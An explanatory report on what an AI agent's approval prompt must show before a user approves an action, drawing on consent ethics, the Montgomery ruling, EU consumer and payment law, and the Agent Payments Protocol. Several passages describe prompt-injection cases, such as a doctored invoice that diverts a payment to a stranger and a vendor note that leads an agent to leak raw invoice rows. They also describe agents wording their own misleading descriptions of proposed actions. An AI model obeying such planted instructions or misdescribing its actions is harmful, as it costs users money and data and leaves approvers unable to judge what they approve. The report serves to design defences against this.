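# What an approval prompt must show before a user approves an AI agent's action

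## What an approval prompt is and what consent to an action requires

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as answering mail, ordering goods, changing files or moving money. An approval prompt is a request that pauses the agent until someone approves or refuses a proposed action. The approver is whoever answers the prompt. This is usually the person who set the task, but it may be a manager, a nurse, or a second program acting for a person. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four (Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's chat mode) left decisions to the user at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action under a permissions policy, and they found no way to switch this off.

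The agent pauses so that the user's approval will count as consent to the action that follows. Whether it does depends first on which facts the prompt contains.

### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text. To let it act, developers connect it to software called the runtime and describe to it the tools it may use. The model acts by writing a tool call, a structured instruction made of a tool's name and its arguments, which are values such as an amount, an address or a file path. A call to pay a bill might name the tool "make payment" and carry three arguments: 480, EUR and an account number. The runtime reads the call and sends the order to the bank. The target of this action is the account that receives the money, and the effect is that €480 moves from one account to another.

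An approval prompt appears after an agent has written a tool call and before the call runs. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal agents in which the runtime pauses at this point, records the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale, and sends the user an approval request. The framework treats clarifying questions separately. An agent asks a clarifying question when it needs information from the user, such as which of two invoices the user means, whereas an approval prompt has to give information to the user. For agents that write a short program containing several calls, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) proposes scanning the finished code and pausing if the scan finds a sensitive tool. An operator can also configure that system to approve automatically, in which case it still pauses but doesn't ask a person for approval.

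### Four things that can differ

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to pay a €480 invoice from a print shop. Before the money moves, there is a request (what the user asked for), a proposal (the agent's tool call) and a prompt (what the approver sees). If the approver says yes, there is also an executed action. These match when all goes well, but each can differ from the next, and each kind of mismatch has different causes and remedies. People tend to talk about all four as if they were one thing.

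The agent may propose something other than what the user requested because the model misreads a decimal point or picks the wrong invoice. This can also happen through prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a line in the invoice file giving a "new" bank account, and the agent follows them. Permissions do not catch this, since an agent fully authorized to pay invoices can still pay the wrong one. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended.

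An approval prompt can omit or paraphrase parts of the action the agent proposed. Its wording may be the agent's description, meaning text about the action that the agent itself has written. If a false bank account has misled the agent, the agent will probably describe the account as the print shop's. The alternative is a trusted display, which ordinary fixed code builds from the recorded action and which the agent cannot influence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface of this kind, which shows the tool, file and recipient as a monitor recorded them.

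The last gap opens after the approver has answered. Hours may pass between proposal and approval, and the arguments may change in the meantime. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system saves a snapshot of the whole pending call, including its parameters and a risk assessment, and resumes from it after approval so that nothing changes. A technical guarantee of this kind is a binding. It is worth having, but it doesn't ensure that the approver saw what the call contained. With a perfect binding, the payment that was pending at approval is the one that runs, even if the approver never saw the amount.

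### Why missing content is a safety failure

Let the prompt for the print shop's invoice read "Pay the invoice?". Here are two ways the day might go.

| | Ordinary case | Diverted case |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Pay the print shop's invoice | Pay the print shop's invoice |
| The agent's proposal | €480 to the supplier | €4,800 to a stranger |
| The prompt | "Pay the invoice?" | "Pay the invoice?" |
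| The action after a yes | €480 to the supplier | €4,800 to a stranger |

The approver's answer can depend only on the prompt and on what the approver already knows. Let p(a) be the prompt that action a produces, k the approver's background knowledge, and d the procedure that turns these into a yes or a no. If p(a) = p(b), then d(p(a), k) = d(p(b), k). This holds for every d, so care, experience and suspicion do not help. The approver can only accept both payments or refuse both. If one invoice in a hundred is diverted, approving every payment loses €48 per prompt on average (a hundredth of €4,800), and refusing every payment blocks 99 good payments for each bad one stopped.

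Adding facts to a prompt helps the user distinguish only the cases in which those facts differ, and the source of each fact matters too. "Pay €480?" lets the user spot an inflated amount, but it looks the same whether the money goes to the print shop or to a stranger. "Pay €480 to the print shop?" distinguishes those two cases if the name comes from the bank's record of who holds the account. If the name comes from the doctored invoice, the prompt names the print shop even when the account is the stranger's.

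The prompt's content should be treated as a safety requirement because an approver can reliably refuse only on facts the prompt shows. The owner may remember having paid the print shop last week, find the account number in the agent's log, or refuse on a hunch, but a designer cannot count on any of these. The prompt is not always the only safeguard. A bank limit of €1,000 per payment would stop the larger transfer whatever the prompt showed, and Michael and Roesner found that 12 of the 21 research proposals they surveyed enforce permissions deterministically, though three of those 12 do so by asking the user. Omitting details from the prompt does less harm where a fixed rule covers the danger. Where designers rely on a person to catch the bad payment, leaving out the payee disables that safeguard, even though the prompt still appears and the log still records the user's approval.

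### The conditions of valid consent

In moral philosophy and medical law, a competent adult's agreement usually changes what another party may do to them or with their property only if it meets the conditions of disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and scope. The person must have the relevant facts, understand them, be free to say no, and be agreeing to the specific act in question.

Consent to an action requires that the prompt disclose the relevant information and that the user understand it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which concerns consent in dealings with social robots, traces informed consent to the principle of autonomy and treats the ability to take in information as a precondition. A prompt that prints the raw tool call, with a long account number in the middle, discloses the payee in a sense, but most approvers will not learn from it who is being paid. Salerno and colleagues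 similarly conclude from earlier research on phone permissions and browser warnings that providing a prompt does not ensure that people understand the request or weigh its consequences.

Consent is voluntary only if the approver can refuse without losing too much. An approver who must either accept one bad step or abandon an hour's work is under some pressure to accept. Salerno and colleagues therefore want systems to distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting the whole approach. Systems also need a rule for when the approver doesn't answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) specifies that the agent should pause in that case, and that the approval screen should make this clear.

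Scope is the condition of consent that is hardest to meet with agents. A patient who agrees to an operation on the left knee has not agreed to one on the right. The limits are less obvious with software, because one instruction can set off dozens of smaller actions, some of which may involve other agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that consent without a clearly defined scope can spread indefinitely, to parties the user never meant to authorize, and that the same authorization may carry a different weight on another day. The problem is greatest for a standing approval, which is permission given once for later actions that stay within stated limits. Software can check the limits in "Pay this print shop up to €500 a month until December", but "Handle the invoices" has hardly any limits to check.

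The owner who answered yes to "Pay the invoice?" had in mind €480 for the print shop. Morally, the owner seems to have given valid consent to that payment but not to the €4,800 transfer, which was therefore unauthorized. This distinction may matter later, when someone has to bear the loss, but it doesn't help at the moment of payment, because the runtime receives only a yes and has no access to what the owner had in mind.

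### Which facts are material

A prompt can't state everything, so we need a test for which facts are relevant enough to disclose. Medical law has one that transfers fairly well. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with insulin-dependent diabetes, was expecting her first child. Diabetic mothers tend to have larger babies, and they face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk. One reason was that the chance of grave harm to the baby was small, at about 0.2% for a nerve injury to the arm and under 0.1% for a trapped umbilical cord leading to brain damage or death. The other, she testified, was that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean section. Shoulder dystocia did occur, and the baby lacked oxygen for up to 12 minutes and was born with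 cerebral palsy.

The Scottish courts found for the health board under an older rule, which normally allowed a doctor not to mention a risk if a responsible body of medical opinion supported that choice. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but in the trial judge's view she had not asked about specific risks. The UK Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Kerr and Reed (2015) reasoned that identifying the risks of an operation takes medical skill, but deciding which ones to tell the patient about does not, because the patient is entitled to choose which risks to run and may have non-medical reasons for her choice.

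Kerr and Reed treat a risk as material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that it would matter to this particular patient. The doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. They add that percentages alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because its significance also depends on its nature, its effect on the patient's life and the options available.

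For an agent's action, the corresponding notion is the material detail, a fact that could change an informed approver's answer. The first limb covers facts that almost anyone would care about, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, and a designer can list these in advance for each kind of action. The second limb, which covers facts that matter to a particular user, is harder to apply. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that reconciles supplier invoices for a user who allows only summary totals to go to the outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but knowing that the file was built from raw rows would change this user's answer. Another user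 might not care, but this user has stated the restriction and the system has it on record, so the system "should know" that the detail matters, in much the sense the judges meant. Hossain and colleagues would have the prompt repeat the restriction word for word and state the combined consequence of the earlier steps and the pending one.

The judgment also bears on who decides. McLellan didn't mention a risk because she knew it would change the patient's answer, and the court treated that knowledge as a further reason why she should have disclosed it. A shop does something similar, at much lower stakes, if it leaves a delivery charge off its agent's prompt because users who see the charge tend to cancel. Patients may decline to hear about risks, and an approver may likewise prefer shorter prompts, but that is the approver's choice. Doctors also have exceptions for emergencies and for information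 that would seriously damage the patient's health, but neither has an obvious counterpart in paying an invoice.

One objection Kerr and Reed considered was that consultations are too short for such discussions. They answered that a legal duty is needed to make hurried doctors pause. The same objection has more force against prompts, since a busy agent may ask many times a day and people who see too many prompts begin to approve without reading. But materiality also limits what a prompt should include. The judges held that a doctor does not discharge the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", let alone by routinely demanding a signature, and a prompt with forty fields would fail on the same ground. The analogy is limited because the case concerns bodily injury, does not bind the makers of payment software, and assumes a conversation in which the patient can ask questions,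 whereas many prompts offer only two buttons.

### Content, rendering and when to ask

A designer who accepts the materiality test has to record its results in a content specification, which lists the facts a prompt must state for a given kind of action and the source of each fact. For the invoice, it would include the amount and currency, from the recorded tool call, and the holder of the receiving account, from the bank. Rendering is the wording, formatting and layout of those facts on a particular device.

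The approval screen in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows why it helps to keep content and rendering apart. It marks easily undone actions in green, hard-to-undo ones in yellow and irreversible ones in red. The fact that an action cannot be undone is content, and the red mark is its rendering. The mark conveys nothing through a voice assistant or to someone who cannot distinguish the colours. If a specification requires only a red icon, these users won't learn that the action is irreversible. Requiring the prompt to state whether the action can be undone avoids this problem. Rendering can still keep the user from seeing content, however. The guide puts the agent's reasons in an expandable panel, which is reasonable for background but would be a poor place for the payee.

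Whether to ask at all is a separate decision, and much of the design work on agents concerns it. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft research prototype in which developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers a prompt, scrolling never does, and a language model determines whether a button click needs one. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which covers agents for scientific computing, the agent can read files and edit the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. Writing elsewhere in the home directory always needs approval, because it could alter the agent's own permissions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes the right threshold as an open question.

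A system can ask for approval at the right time but omit what the user needs to know, as when it asks only "Pay the invoice?" Deciding when to ask and deciding what to show draw on overlapping facts. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) gives reviewers of tool calls criteria for choosing between executing, asking and refusing. A call may run directly only if the task or earlier observations settle the target, scope, recipient, dose, amount and other required information. A missing safety-critical value is a reason to ask a person. These criteria determine how to handle the call, but they don't ensure that the person asked sees the values that prompted the question.

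### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, sets general rules for human oversight. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, either because of a use listed in Annex III or because they belong to certain regulated products under Annex I. An agent that pays a firm's bills is not high-risk merely because it acts through tool calls.

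The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, except in some law enforcement and border uses.

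Article 14 does not mention approval prompts or list the facts they must contain. A provider could argue that a person must know what an output will do before they can interpret it correctly or decide to override it. That reading seems sound for a system that asks before it acts, but the provider would still have to work out which facts the person needs.

These duties also do not apply yet. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, under the amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on EUR-Lex). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market before the rules apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers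 must comply by 2 August 2030.

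## European law on online orders and payments

EU consumer law protects private shoppers, but not the owner who pays a print shop's invoice, because that owner is acting for a business. The Consumer Rights Directive requires a trader to state certain terms just before a consumer places an online order. The EU's rules on payment security require a bank to make the payer aware of certain facts before the money moves. Both lists set out what a person must know before their approval binds them, but they differ considerably. Legislators wrote both for people who click the buttons themselves.

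Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a coffee machine. The agent finds one at an online roastery for €89, plus €6 for delivery. The price is low because the machine comes with a coffee plan at €24 a month, which runs for at least twelve months and then renews until the customer cancels. The first payment is €119, including one month of the plan. Eleven more payments of €24 follow, so the shopper will spend at least €383.

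### What the trader must state before the order

In Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, the EU (2011) regulates contracts that a consumer makes online and has to pay for. Directly before the order, the trader must make the consumer aware, clearly and prominently, of four things:

- the main characteristics of the goods or services
- the total price, including taxes, delivery and any other charges
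- the duration of the contract, or the conditions for ending it if it is open-ended or renews automatically
- any minimum period for which the consumer is committed

The roastery must therefore state which machine it is selling, the price with delivery, the €24 a month, the twelve-month minimum, the renewal and how to cancel. It does not have to state the €383 total, because the directive requires a subscription's cost per billing period but not the sum over the minimum term. The shopper has to work out the total, which an approval prompt could easily do instead.

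The terms must also be placed where the consumer can read and understand them before confirming the order. According to a recital to the directive, they should appear close to the point of confirmation. A roastery that mentions the minimum term only on a product page three clicks earlier does not meet this requirement.

Under Article 8(4), a trader using a channel that allows little space or time must still give the main characteristics of the goods or services, the trader's identity, the total price, the right of withdrawal, and the duration of the contract with the conditions for ending it. The trader may supply the rest of the usual information in another suitable way. This comes close to specifying the minimum content for any device. The list includes the trader's identity, which is not among the four items in Article 8(2), although the trader must in any case give it before the contract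 binds the consumer.

### The words on the button

Article 8(2) also requires the trader to ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay. If the consumer orders by clicking a button, its label must consist only of the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. Otherwise the order does not bind the consumer.

This sanction applies when the trader fails to get the shopper's acknowledgement of the obligation to pay or mislabels the button, but not when it fails to show the required terms. A roastery that labels its button correctly and hides the twelve-month minimum breaks the directive, but this provision does not release the shopper from the contract. Any remedy would have to come from other rules.

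In 2018 a man identified in the case as B. used Booking.com to choose four double rooms at a hotel in northern Germany for the following year. The site showed him the prices, and he entered his companions' names and clicked a button labelled "complete booking". When he did not turn up, the hotel billed him €2,240 in cancellation fees. A German court asked whether it should judge the button's label alone or the whole booking process.

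In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that only the words on the button count. It reasoned that the directive would fail in its aim if consumers had to infer from the circumstances that they were making a binding promise to pay. It saw no need to weigh this against the interests of business, because rewording a button is not a significant burden. It left the German court to decide whether German speakers necessarily associate "booking" with payment. The German court had already remarked that people often use the word for a free reservation.

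B. presumably knew that hotels charge for rooms. For this one fact, however, a trader may not rely on what the customer probably knows.

The button rule also covers payments that may never fall due. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Online orders* (2024), a German tenant had used a website to hire a debt recovery company to reclaim excess rent. He would owe the company a third of the annual rent saved, but only if it succeeded. The landlords argued that he had never properly authorized the company to act for him, because its order button did not mention payment. The court held that the trader must make the obligation to pay clear at the time of the order, even if it depends on a later condition. A consumer who did not get this information is not bound, but may still confirm the order afterwards. The ruling suggests that an approval prompt should show a charge even if the user may never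 have to pay it.

In both cases a person clicked the button. If an agent clicks it, only the agent may see the label. The trader must make the consumer aware, and it is unclear whether a label that only software has processed can do that. The shopper's last step may be to tap "Approve" in an assistant. The reasoning in *Fuhrmann-2* suggests that the words about payment belong on that button, though the judges did not consider whether an assistant's prompt could count as the ordering button.

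### How dynamic linking works

Once the agent has placed the order, the roastery needs its €119. EU law generally requires a bank to apply strong customer authentication to an online payment. The bank checks the payer by at least two independent means, such as a password and a phone, or a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments there is a further requirement, which *Dynamic linking*, Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, sets out in four parts:

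1. The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
3. The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and to that payee's identity.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

One way to build such a code is to compute it from the amount m and the payee p with a secret key k. The code is c = F_k(m, p), where F is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. Before the bank pays an amount m′ to a payee p′, it computes F_k(m′, p′) and compares the result with c. If a malicious program has changed €119 to €1,190, or replaced the roastery's account with another, the two values will not match and the bank refuses the payment.

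Dynamic linking binds the authentication code to the amount and the payee. Article 5 also requires a trusted display of these two facts, so the bank must protect the authenticity and integrity of the information it shows the payer throughout authentication. Without this protection, malware could show €119 on the screen while the code was bound to a payment of €1,190.

The final amount isn't always known when the payer agrees. For example, a hotel may ask to block €300 on a guest's card before anyone knows the size of the bill. The authentication code must then be specific to the amount the guest agreed to block.

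The regulation does not prescribe a technique. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency that answers questions about these rules, addressed timing in its *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking*. An industry group had described mobile transfers in which the payer authenticates before the system has the amount and payee. The Authority replied that a provider may generate the code away from the payer's device, and at any stage before the payer's final authorization, provided it meets all the requirements of Article 5. Among other things, Article 5 requires that the payer be aware of the amount and payee. The same condition would apply to an agent that collects a fingerprint in the morning and chooses a shop in the afternoon.

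### Batches and partial account numbers

Firms often pay many invoices at once by sending the bank a file. For such a batch, Article 5 requires a code specific to the total amount and to the specified payees. Malta's central bank asked whether the code had to cover every account in the file, since a file might contain thousands. The European Banking Authority answered in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* that the provider must link the code to every payee, and that changing, adding or deleting a single account number makes the code invalid.

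The binding covers every payee in a batch, but the European Banking Authority asks only that payers be able to check the list of payees if they wish. It gave this answer in *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, after another questioner pointed out that nobody can realistically take in every payee in a large batch during authentication.

This concession is reasonable for a payroll clerk who built the file or at least knows what should be in it. It is riskier when an agent has assembled the file, because the owner may see the payees for the first time in the prompt. If the owner approves the batch without opening the list, the bank will protect any diverted payment in it against later changes. A better prompt might show on the first screen any payees that are new or whose account number has changed since the last batch, and leave the familiar ones in the list.

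The wording on batches also leaves a small gap. Suppose a firm owes €480 to the print shop and €4,800 to its landlord, and the agent swaps the two amounts. The total and the payees stay the same, so a code tied only to them would remain valid. A bank can close the gap by tying the code to each amount as well, but the provision on batches does not expressly require this.

Some authentication devices accept only digits, but an International Bank Account Number (IBAN), the standard European account number, also contains letters. In its *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the European Banking Authority allowed the code to include only a meaningful part of the IBAN, "or none at all", as long as the provider meets the four requirements. This can be consistent with the answer on batches because a code can be linked to an account without being calculated from the whole number. A provider could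 store the full order, for example, and tie the code to that record.

If a code depended only on the last four digits of the payee's account number, about one other account in 10,000 would share them by chance. A fraudster with such an account could receive the money without invalidating the code, which would fail the requirement that any change of payee invalidates it. The Authority added that the regulation does not specify how a provider should identify the payee, and mentioned the IBAN only as an example.

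### From an account number to a checked name

A payer usually cannot tell from an account number who will receive the money. A German IBAN has 22 characters, and few people could recognize even their landlord's. Its check digits catch most typing errors but do not identify the account holder. If a doctored invoice leads an agent to use a stranger's account number, the bank can display that number accurately and the owner can still approve the payment. Dynamic linking does not prevent this, because it ensures only that the payment matches what the owner approved.

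EU Regulation 2024/886 on instant payments introduced verification of payee, which checks the payee's name against a better source, the payee's bank. The payer, or software acting for the payer, enters a name and an IBAN. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match and tells the payer the result before the payer authorizes the transfer. If the name is nearly right, the payer sees the name on record at the payee's bank. If it is wrong, the payer gets a warning but can still go ahead. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation* cites the European Central Bank's explanation that providers must offer the check for standard transfers as well as instant ones. Banks in the euro area have had to offer it since 9 October 2025, and those in other member states must do so by 9 July 2027.

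The check would expose the doctored invoice if the agent entered the print shop's name, because the stranger's bank would report a mismatch. But suppose the invoice also claimed that a company called Northfield Services now collects the print shop's bills, and a company of that name really held the account. The agent would then enter "Northfield Services" and the bank would confirm a match. The check establishes that the name belongs to the account, not that the user meant to pay that company. To let the user judge that, the prompt needs to show the payee from the user's own request or address book beside the name the bank confirmed.

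There is little evidence on how well these rules work. The European Banking Authority's *EBA E-mail alert* (2025) announced a joint report with the European Central Bank on payment fraud from 2022 to 2024. The report found that strong customer authentication had contributed to reducing fraud, although new types were emerging. This finding covers authentication as a whole, so it does not show the separate effect of displaying the amount and payee. The data also end before the euro-area duty to check names began, so they cannot show whether that check works.

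### The Payment Services Regulation in late 2026

The EU is about to replace the directive behind these authentication rules. The European Commission proposed a new Payment Services Regulation in June 2023, and Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the Council adopted its position at the end of October 2026 and Parliament's economic affairs committee then backed the text by 45 votes to two. As of early December, the plenary vote was provisionally due on 14 December. Blocking or changing the text at this stage would require the votes of more than half of all members of Parliament.

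Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, The Paypers expects the main fraud rules to start between November 2028 and January 2029, and the extended name check to start between May and July 2029. The extended check will also cover credit transfers outside the present scheme and, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), identifiers other than the IBAN.

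The proposed regulation would hardly change the facts that a payer must approve. The compromise text of April 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still requires authentication for remote payments to link the transaction to a specific amount and payee. The details may still change, because the European Banking Authority would have to draft new technical standards within a year of the regulation's entry into force.

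Consumers will gain a right to a refund if a fraudster impersonates their own bank or payment provider, provided they report it promptly. This right would probably not cover losses from a false account number planted in an invoice, because that fraudster is impersonating a supplier. A provider may have to bear the cost of a defective payment caused by its failure to apply the name check, but this does not apply to a provider that gave a correct warning, so the payer's decision at the prompt will still matter.

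### Agents that pay

Merchants can already collect some payments, such as monthly subscriptions, without authenticating the customer each time. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (merchant-initiated transaction), argues that the new regulation does not allow this for purchases made by an agent. Under the April text, a merchant-initiated transaction can skip authentication only if the payee starts it without any involvement of the payer. A purchase that an agent makes at the customer's request does not meet that condition, though a payment under a standing mandate that the customer gives to the merchant itself still would.

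The coffee plan is a mandate of this kind. The roastery could collect the eleven later payments without asking again, so what the shopper learned at the start matters more. The April text requires strong authentication when a customer sets up such a mandate remotely with the payment provider's involvement. It has a separate rule for recurring credit transfers that the payer's bank makes at the payee's request. The payer and payee must have agreed on the frequency and amounts and, if the amounts can vary, on the circumstances in which they may vary. "Handle my coffee" specifies none of these terms, which are a reasonable starting point for what any standing approval should contain.

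The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has addressed agents more directly. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes guidance that the regulator published in November 2026. The guidance focuses mainly on agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorization. EU authorities had apparently issued no comparable guidance on agents that make payments by then, though the law firm Osborne Clarke thinks they might.

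The law firm Ashurst believes that, under the existing rules, strong authentication applies whenever an agent initiates a payment for a payer. The Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether the bank is then checking the consumer's identity or the agent's delegated authority. It suggests that a consumer might authenticate once, when setting up the agent, or put certain merchants on a list of trusted beneficiaries so that later payments to them need no further authentication.

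A shopper who authenticates only at the outset may know neither the amount nor the payee of any later purchase. One who lists the roastery as trusted has chosen the payee but has not agreed to any particular amount. The Solicitors Journal accepts that such arrangements must satisfy the authentication rules in substance as well as form, and that confirming every purchase would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

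### Whether amount and payee are enough

An obvious complaint about dynamic linking is that people don't decide whether to buy something based only on its price and the shop's name. For the coffee machine, the two lists have little in common.

| Fact about the purchase | Trader must state it directly before the order | Bank must make the payer aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| €119 due today | In effect, through the price terms | Yes |
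| The roastery is the payee | No, though the trader must identify itself before the contract binds | Yes |
| The model of machine | Yes, as a main characteristic | No |
| €24 a month for the plan | Yes | No |
| Twelve-month minimum | Yes | No |
| Automatic renewal and how to cancel | Yes | No |

If the roastery also sells the same machine without a plan for €113, or €119 with delivery, the bank's prompt is "Pay €119 to the roastery?" in both cases. A shopper who wants only the machine cannot tell from that prompt whether they are approving the version with the plan, which costs another €264, so the prompt is inadequate as a request for consent to the purchase.

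Dynamic linking, however, has the narrower purpose of stopping someone from inflating a payment or sending it elsewhere. That kind of fraud changes the amount or the payee, and the bank knows both because it needs them to execute the payment. It has no comparable knowledge of the coffee machine. If the EU required banks to display the goods and the contract terms, they would mostly be repeating what the merchant had told them, and a false description might look more credible on a bank's screen. A short prompt is also easier to read, and "main characteristics" is too vague for a bank to check by machine.

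This defence relies on the shopper having already seen the terms of the order. Someone who orders from the roastery's website without an agent sees both lists, first at the checkout and then in the bank's app. If an agent handles the checkout, it may be the only one to see the terms, which leaves the shopper with only the bank's prompt. The two facts in that prompt are enough for someone who has already seen the terms, but too few on their own. In an experiment, researchers measured the harm of showing only those two.

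The remedy is probably to keep the bank's prompt short and have the assistant show the terms of the order in a separate prompt, using the shop's record rather than the agent's description. The signed purchase mandates of the Agent Payments Protocol are one attempt to make such terms part of what the user approves. The law gives every consumer the same items, so some users would need more than the full order list. For a shopper who told the agent "no subscriptions", the prompt should first show that this purchase breaks that instruction.

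## Purchases under the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases that an AI agent makes on a user's behalf. Online payment systems are generally designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a shop's website, so a shop or bank dealing with an agent has no direct evidence that the user wanted the purchase. AP2 provides this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user approved. A bank's prompt covers only the amount and the payee, but a mandate can also cover the terms of the order.

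In April 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop the payment specifications, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Google also released version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is away and is numbered as a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* uses older names, with an "intent mandate" for the user's instructions and a "cart mandate" for the chosen goods. In version 0.2 a Checkout Mandate roughly replaces both, and a separate Payment Mandate authorizes the payment.

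### Five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

- The Shopping Agent finds products, assembles the order and carries out the purchase.
- The Merchant sells the goods and issues the final checkout.
- The Credential Provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
- The Merchant Payment Processor processes the payment for the merchant.
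- The Trusted Surface shows the user what the agent proposes and obtains the user's consent.

One company may play several roles. For example, the maker of a shopping app could run both the agent and the Trusted Surface. But the Trusted Surface must be fixed code, without a language model. Under the specification, the Shopping Agent is expected to use a language model, and the other three roles may use one. All checks on mandates must run in fixed code, even at a merchant that otherwise uses an agent.

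These rules follow from the view in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* that preventing prompt injection is infeasible for now, and that every agent is therefore a potential attacker. The protocol tries to limit the damage a misled agent can do.

### The signed checkout and the two mandates

Suppose an agent has filled a basket at an online shoe shop. The shop returns a digitally signed record of the order, called a checkout. Anyone with the shop's public key can then confirm that the shop issued it and that nobody has changed it since.

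Software next computes a hash h = H(J) of the signed checkout J, where H is the hash function. The hash is a short string that depends on every character in J. If someone changes the price from €112 to €125, the changed record J′ will have a different hash, because it is practically impossible to find a second record with the same hash as J.

Both mandates contain h, under different field names. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* define the fields for a final purchase:

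| Mandate | Field | Content | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | vct | Type and version of the mandate | Yes |
| Checkout | checkout_jwt | The checkout that the merchant signed | Yes |
| Checkout | checkout_hash | The hash h | Yes |
| Checkout | iat, exp | Times of creation and expiry | No |
| Payment | vct | Type and version of the mandate | Yes |
| Payment | transaction_id | The hash h | Yes |
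| Payment | payee | The merchant's identifier and name, with an optional website | Yes |
| Payment | payment_amount | The amount and currency | Yes |
| Payment | payment_instrument | The identifier and type of the card or account, with an optional description | Yes |
| Payment | pisp | A firm that initiates the payment for the user | No |
| Payment | execution_date | The date of payment, if not immediate | No |
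| Payment | risk_data | Risk signals that the Trusted Surface collected | No |
| Payment | iat, exp | Times of creation and expiry | No |

The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate. The Payment Mandate, which does not list the goods, goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. If an attacker attaches a Payment Mandate for the shoes to a different order, the hashes will not match and the processor must refuse the payment. This hash ties the payment to everything in the checkout, whereas dynamic linking ties it to the amount and payee.

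How much that protects the user depends on what the merchant puts in the checkout, which AP2 leaves to other standards. One of these, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), covers the rest of the shopping process. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires the checkout to include the items, totals, currency and links to documents such as the terms of service. Return and refund policies are optional. There is no required top-level field for a subscription's minimum term, so the roastery with the twelve-month coffee plan could apparently state that term only on a linked page. The hash would then cover the page's address but not its text, which the roastery could change later.

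### What the Trusted Surface must show

The agent writes the content of both mandates and passes it to the Trusted Surface, which must display it, obtain the user's authorization and consent, and create the signed mandates. The surface may be a part of the shopping app that runs fixed code, a separate wallet or banking app, or the user's browser or phone's operating system.

AP2's *Glossary* defines mandate content as the payload that the agent creates and the surface renders. Read strictly, this definition requires the surface to show every field, including the goods in the signed checkout. However, the checkout arrives as an encoded string that shoppers cannot read. The surface has to decode it, and the specification does not list which facts, from the checkout or the rest of the mandate, must appear in readable form.

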